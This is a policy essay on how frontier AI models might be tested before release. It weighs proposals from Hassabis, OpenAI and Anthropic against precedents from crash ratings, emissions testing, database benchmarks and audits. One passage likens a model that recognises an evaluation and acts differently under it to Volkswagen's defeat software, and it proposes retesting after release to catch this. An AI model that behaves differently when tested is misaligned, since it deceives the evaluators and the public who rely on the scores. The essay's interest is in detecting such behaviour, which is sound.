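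Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and the US government oversees. The body would write the test protocols, and developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the protocols had been shown to work, the most advanced models would have to pass the tests before deployment in the United States. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts this gradual start with Amodei's plan, under which an agency could block releases from its first day.

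OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes compulsory evaluation by CAISI once the office has enough staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not stop a release. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they responded.

These plans all concern serious dangers, so none would require A and B to take the same coding test unless the result was relevant to a danger such as hacking.

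### The case for common reporting with a free choice of tests

Anthropic's (2026) policy framework, from the same month, gives outsiders a smaller role than Amodei's essay does. It would require large developers to run their own tests for the four dangers, publish a summary with each major release and issue a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would examine the models and publish its own view of the risks, but it would not have to give every developer's model the same test.

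Anthropic gives the practical reason that a mature group of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist. It also wants a reader with only the public version of a report to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone with all the developer's information. A report that gave only A's score would not meet that aim, because the reader couldn't work out how much the second try had contributed.

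### The case for keeping measurement voluntary for now

Those who would wait to require a common measurement argue that the science is not ready. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned in early 2025 that capability evaluations were not mature enough for the role policymakers expected them to play. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, still found no settled science of assessing advanced models. Nguyen and Tabassi previously advised the NSA and NIST on AI.

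However, they don't conclude that the government should wait. They want a new body to say openly that its early results deserve only provisional confidence, and to certify companies' processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single version's score. Such certificates would suit models that change often, but they wouldn't tell a buyer which of two models is better at programming.

Hassabis treats the voluntary period as a trial but does not say what result would end it. One option is to apply Regnault's comparison to laboratories and make the test compulsory only if their scores for the same models agree within a margin set in advance.

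### Outside runs at least a week before launch

A separate proposal from 2026 would extend outside testing to every benchmark score in a launch announcement or system card, including scores for ordinary tasks such as coding. The developer would give an independent tester online access to the model at least a week before release and choose which benchmarks to run. The tester would run them by a standard method and publish the results on launch day. If the developer preferred its own harness or tools, the tester could also run the model with those and report both scores.

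The tester would publish two scores for A, 60% with the standard setup and 84% with the company's own setup, beside B's 81%. The tester could also run one company's private tests on competitors' models without revealing the questions. Under the proposal, the testers would ideally be nonprofits funded by companies, governments and donors, with no dominant funder and no company representatives on their boards.

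Letting developers choose the benchmarks is a weakness, because A's developer could leave out any test on which B does better. A short compulsory list would fix this. Another difficulty, acknowledged in the proposal, is verifying that customers receive the version that was tested.

A week is enough time to run many tests but not to examine the results closely. Running 500 tasks five times in each of two setups produces 5,000 transcripts. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, reading them all takes about 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks. A tester with a small staff would have to read a sample or rely on other models to find cheating. Five repetitions of ARC-AGI-3 alone, in both harnesses at the "max" setting, would cost about $217,000 at the prices of GPT-6 Astra's runs.

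The proposal relies on competition and large customers instead of a law. If one company accepted outside testing, its rivals' refusals would look suspicious, and governments or businesses could demand such results before signing contracts. Until the outside testers exist, companies could agree on shared methods for public benchmarks and jointly publish new scores for their current and older models. This would settle the number of tries for A and B without a new institution, but each company would still be scoring its own models.

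### Crash ratings and vehicle emissions

Since 1997, Euro NCAP, a group backed by European governments, motoring clubs and consumer organisations, has rated how well new cars protect people in a crash. Manufacturers don't have to take part, but the group can buy a car and test it anyway. Volvo earned the top rating five months after carmakers initially complained that the tests were too severe for any car to achieve it.

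Euro NCAP has since made its tests harder many times. In 2005 the Fiat Punto earned five stars for adult protection, but in 2017 a Punto still on sale received zero stars overall. The test had changed far more than the car, so a rating means little without its year. European law separately sets minimum crash standards for all new models, which keeps the worst cars off the road, and buyers can use the stars to compare the rest.

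Carmakers also learned what the tests measured. In 2012, a US insurers' institute added a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Four years later, it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had top marks for the driver's side, and only one did equally well.

Emissions tests failed more seriously. In Europe's old procedure, a car followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. Carmakers paid technical firms to carry out or supervise the test for a national authority, and could legally choose favourable conditions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that real fuel use typically exceeded official figures by 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2015.

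Volkswagen also broke the law, using software in its diesel cars that recognised the test from signs such as steering wheel position and fully switched on the pollution controls only then. In 2015, US regulators said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving. The first evidence came from West Virginia University researchers, who had driven cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed the excess emissions. Europe added a road test in 2017, but at first new models could pass it while emitting up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

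### Computer benchmarks and face recognition

In the 1980s, computer companies measured database speed in whatever way suited them. Eight companies founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council in 1988 to agree on common tests. Its best-known benchmarks measure how many transactions, such as orders or payments, a system completes in a given time, and what the system costs relative to that speed. Sellers run the tests themselves, but an approved auditor must certify the result. The seller publishes a full report, which competitors have 60 days to challenge.

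In 1993, a consulting firm accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database only to raise its benchmark score. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules, and the Transaction Processing Performance Council later banned features designed for a benchmark. Later that decade, suppliers learned to prepare answers to another benchmark's known questions in advance, and scores rose sharply. In 1999, the council replaced that benchmark with two versions, one that allowed this preparation and one that restricted it. Few companies published results on the version that allowed it, and the council retired that version in 2005. Companies that can choose tend to publish only one kind of score, so it may be necessary to require both a standard score and a company-specific one.

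NIST's face recognition tests come closer to a blind comparison. Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs the developers haven't seen. A program can wrongly accept a stranger or wrongly reject the right person, and developers can reduce either error by allowing more of the other. NIST therefore fixes the rate of wrong acceptances and compares how often the programs wrongly reject the right person.

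A single average still hid important differences. In 2019, NIST tested 189 face-recognition programs and found that many wrongly matched people from some demographic groups 10 to 100 times as often as people from others. Amazon did not submit its cloud service, which it said did not fit the test's format. NIST's results also could not show how police would use the software. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a program matched a poor image from a shop's camera to his driving-licence photograph.

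### Financial accounts

After the crash of 1929, the US Congress required companies that sold shares to the public to publish audited accounts. Accountants developed common rules, but the rules still allow choices. Suppose a shop buys one item for $10 and an identical one for $12, then sells one of them for $15. Its profit is $5 if it counts the older item as sold and $3 if it counts the newer one. US rules permit both methods, but a listed company that counts the newer item has to disclose how far this understates the value of its remaining stock, here by $2. Readers can then convert one profit figure into the other. An AI reporting rule could similarly let A's developer give A two tries if it also published the results of the first.

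Auditors were the weak point. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid large debts. Congress then created an oversight board and restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients. The board's inspectors still found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, though they had chosen some of those audits because they looked risky.

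Nguyen and colleagues draw a similar lesson from credit-rating agencies, which were paid by bond issuers to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing software but not for writing the standards, and they would have public-interest institutions run the evaluations. This would reduce the companies' influence more than adding independent members to the board of an industry-funded body, because companies could not threaten to withdraw funding for the standards.

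### What carries over to AI

The database council's approach would help with the harness problem because it measures a complete system, including the software around the database, at a stated price. An AI tester could likewise rate a model together with its tools, memory settings and number of tries, as long as customers can buy that configuration. Model A with two tries would then be a separate entry costing up to twice as much per task, and a buyer could decide whether the extra 24 points were worth it.

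NIST's method of fixing one quantity and comparing another also applies to language models. Testers could fix the spending per task and compare the share of tasks solved. But keeping the test blind would be harder, because these models, like Amazon's service, usually run on their developers' servers.

The Volkswagen case is the best argument for testing again after release. A model that recognises an evaluation poses the same problem for a tester as software that recognises a laboratory. An outsider could send new tasks through an ordinary customer account and compare the results with those from before the launch. If A's score fell from 60% to 45% on equally hard tasks, either the model had changed or it had treated the official test differently.

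Other features of car crash ratings don't transfer as well to AI. Decades of accident and injury research link a crash-test dummy's readings to real injuries, but nobody has comparable evidence linking most AI scores to results at work or to harm. Testers therefore don't know enough to justify a star rating for general AI capability, although they could justify one for fault repair under stated conditions. Cars also stay on sale for years with few changes, while developers may replace or retrain an AI model within months, so an AI rating would go out of date much sooner.

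### Locking in a poor test

If lawmakers had chosen a compulsory coding test in early 2025, SWE-bench Verified would have been an obvious candidate. OpenAI stopped using it within about a year because of leaked and faulty tasks. Euro NCAP could change its car safety tests without legislation, but Europe's laboratory emissions cycle stayed in force until 2017, long after researchers had documented the gap between its results and emissions in real driving.

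Hassabis answers this objection by proposing that his standards body update its evaluations, perhaps every quarter, and retire tests that no longer separate the best models. The body would at first consult developers about the tests, then build its own hidden ones. Revising the tests this often would make scores harder to compare, because a model tested in March and another tested in April could face different questions, and linking their scores would again require retesting older models.

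Frequent revision also gives considerable power to whoever revises the test. Anthropic proposes an agency whose rule-making authority would be subject to procedural and judicial checks. Giving developers advance notice of changes, as Euro NCAP does for carmakers, would be another check, though developers would use the time to prepare for the test.

Compulsory reporting carries less of this risk because an outdated field in a report only takes up space. An outdated test can rank models in the wrong order or let a dangerous model pass.

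### False confidence

A compulsory test may persuade people that a model is safe when it has only failed to do a particular task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identify three assumptions behind that inference for an existing model:

- Evaluators have thought of every important way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task would also fail at the dangerous activity the task represents.
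- Evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

If each assumption had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be only about a 50% chance that all three were true. The second assumption fails whenever a model can cause the same harm another way. For example, a model that can't write a new computer virus could still get into a network by tricking an employee into revealing a password.

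Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish and justify these assumptions, with review by outside experts. If the justification was inadequate, the developer would have to stop. They think evaluators might be able to justify the assumptions for misuse by people, but see no current way to do so for an AI system acting on its own. Applied strictly, their rule could halt the development of advanced models today. Governments that don't want a halt could adopt the disclosure requirement without the requirement to stop.

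The objection is much weaker when a high score is used to trigger safeguards, because a model that completes a realistic attack is capable of one. A compulsory test would avoid much of the false confidence if models scoring above a threshold required extra precautions and those below it were not certified as safe.

### Delay and cost

OpenAI wants a statutory deadline for CAISI's evaluations. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's plan, objects that the requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Suppose CAISI had two teams that each needed 20 days per model, and five developers submitted models on the same day. With a 30-day deadline, the teams would finish only two evaluations in time, and the other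 three models could be released without a completed evaluation.

Removing the deadline would let an understaffed office delay every product, including updates that fix security flaws. It would be better to fund enough testers before the duty begins and define which changes require a new test. OpenAI also asks for clear rules on retesting. The institute warns that Congress could override state laws quickly, then spend years developing the methods and finding the assessors the federal system needs. To avoid a gap, Congress could keep the state laws in force until the federal tests work.

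Small developers would struggle to pay for repeated runs and outside reviews, and large companies could benefit from rules that their competitors can't afford. The leading developers' proposals all exempt small firms. OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) would limit the rules to the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems. Anthropic would cover a developer only if its models needed more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and it either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

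These exemptions answer the cost objection but create a gap in coverage. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the standard formula, a third of Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on capability may then make sense. Hassabis already defines the most advanced models by their benchmark scores, but under that definition a start-up would have to run some tests on its model to learn whether it was exempt. A short, free screening test run by the government would keep that burden small.

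### Open-weight and foreign models

Hassabis would apply his rules to the most advanced models from any country, whether open or closed. A US agency could keep a foreign company from selling access to an untested model in the United States. It would have much more trouble stopping Americans from downloading an open model's parameters from a server abroad, and nobody can recall copies that people already have.

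Open-weight models also need a different test. OpenAI wants evaluators to assess a model together with its safeguards, which makes sense when the developer controls the service. But anyone who downloads a model's parameters can remove many of its safeguards, so a score measured with them in place would understate the danger. Lehane warns against using safety rules to restrict open models indirectly and argues that most of them compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. A rule based on measured ability would exempt those models but cover the few that reached the threshold.

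Open models are easier to compare because CAISI can download a Chinese developer's model and run it under the same protocol as American ones without the developer's permission. But it can do so only after release, unless the developer cooperates or delays publishing the parameters, as happened with Kimi K3.

Government purchasing rules could cover some foreign models without banning them for everyone. OpenAI proposes barring federal agencies from using advanced systems that lack a recognised safety evaluation. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) recommends that agencies ask sellers for results from public CAISI tests. Taylor, who helped set up the government's AI testing office, cites FIPS 140, a programme in which NIST has validated encryption products since 1995. Federal demand created a market for validated products, but in recent years companies have often waited more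 than a year for approval, which is longer than many AI models remain current.

Taylor rejects the worry that public tests would help people evade them, because cryptographers publish their algorithms and still rely on them. The comparison supports publishing the method but not the questions. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works because each user has a secret key. A benchmark's questions need similar secrecy, because it stops being useful once developers can train on the answers. If the current questions were hidden, a federal buyer could compare A and B on questions that neither developer had seen.
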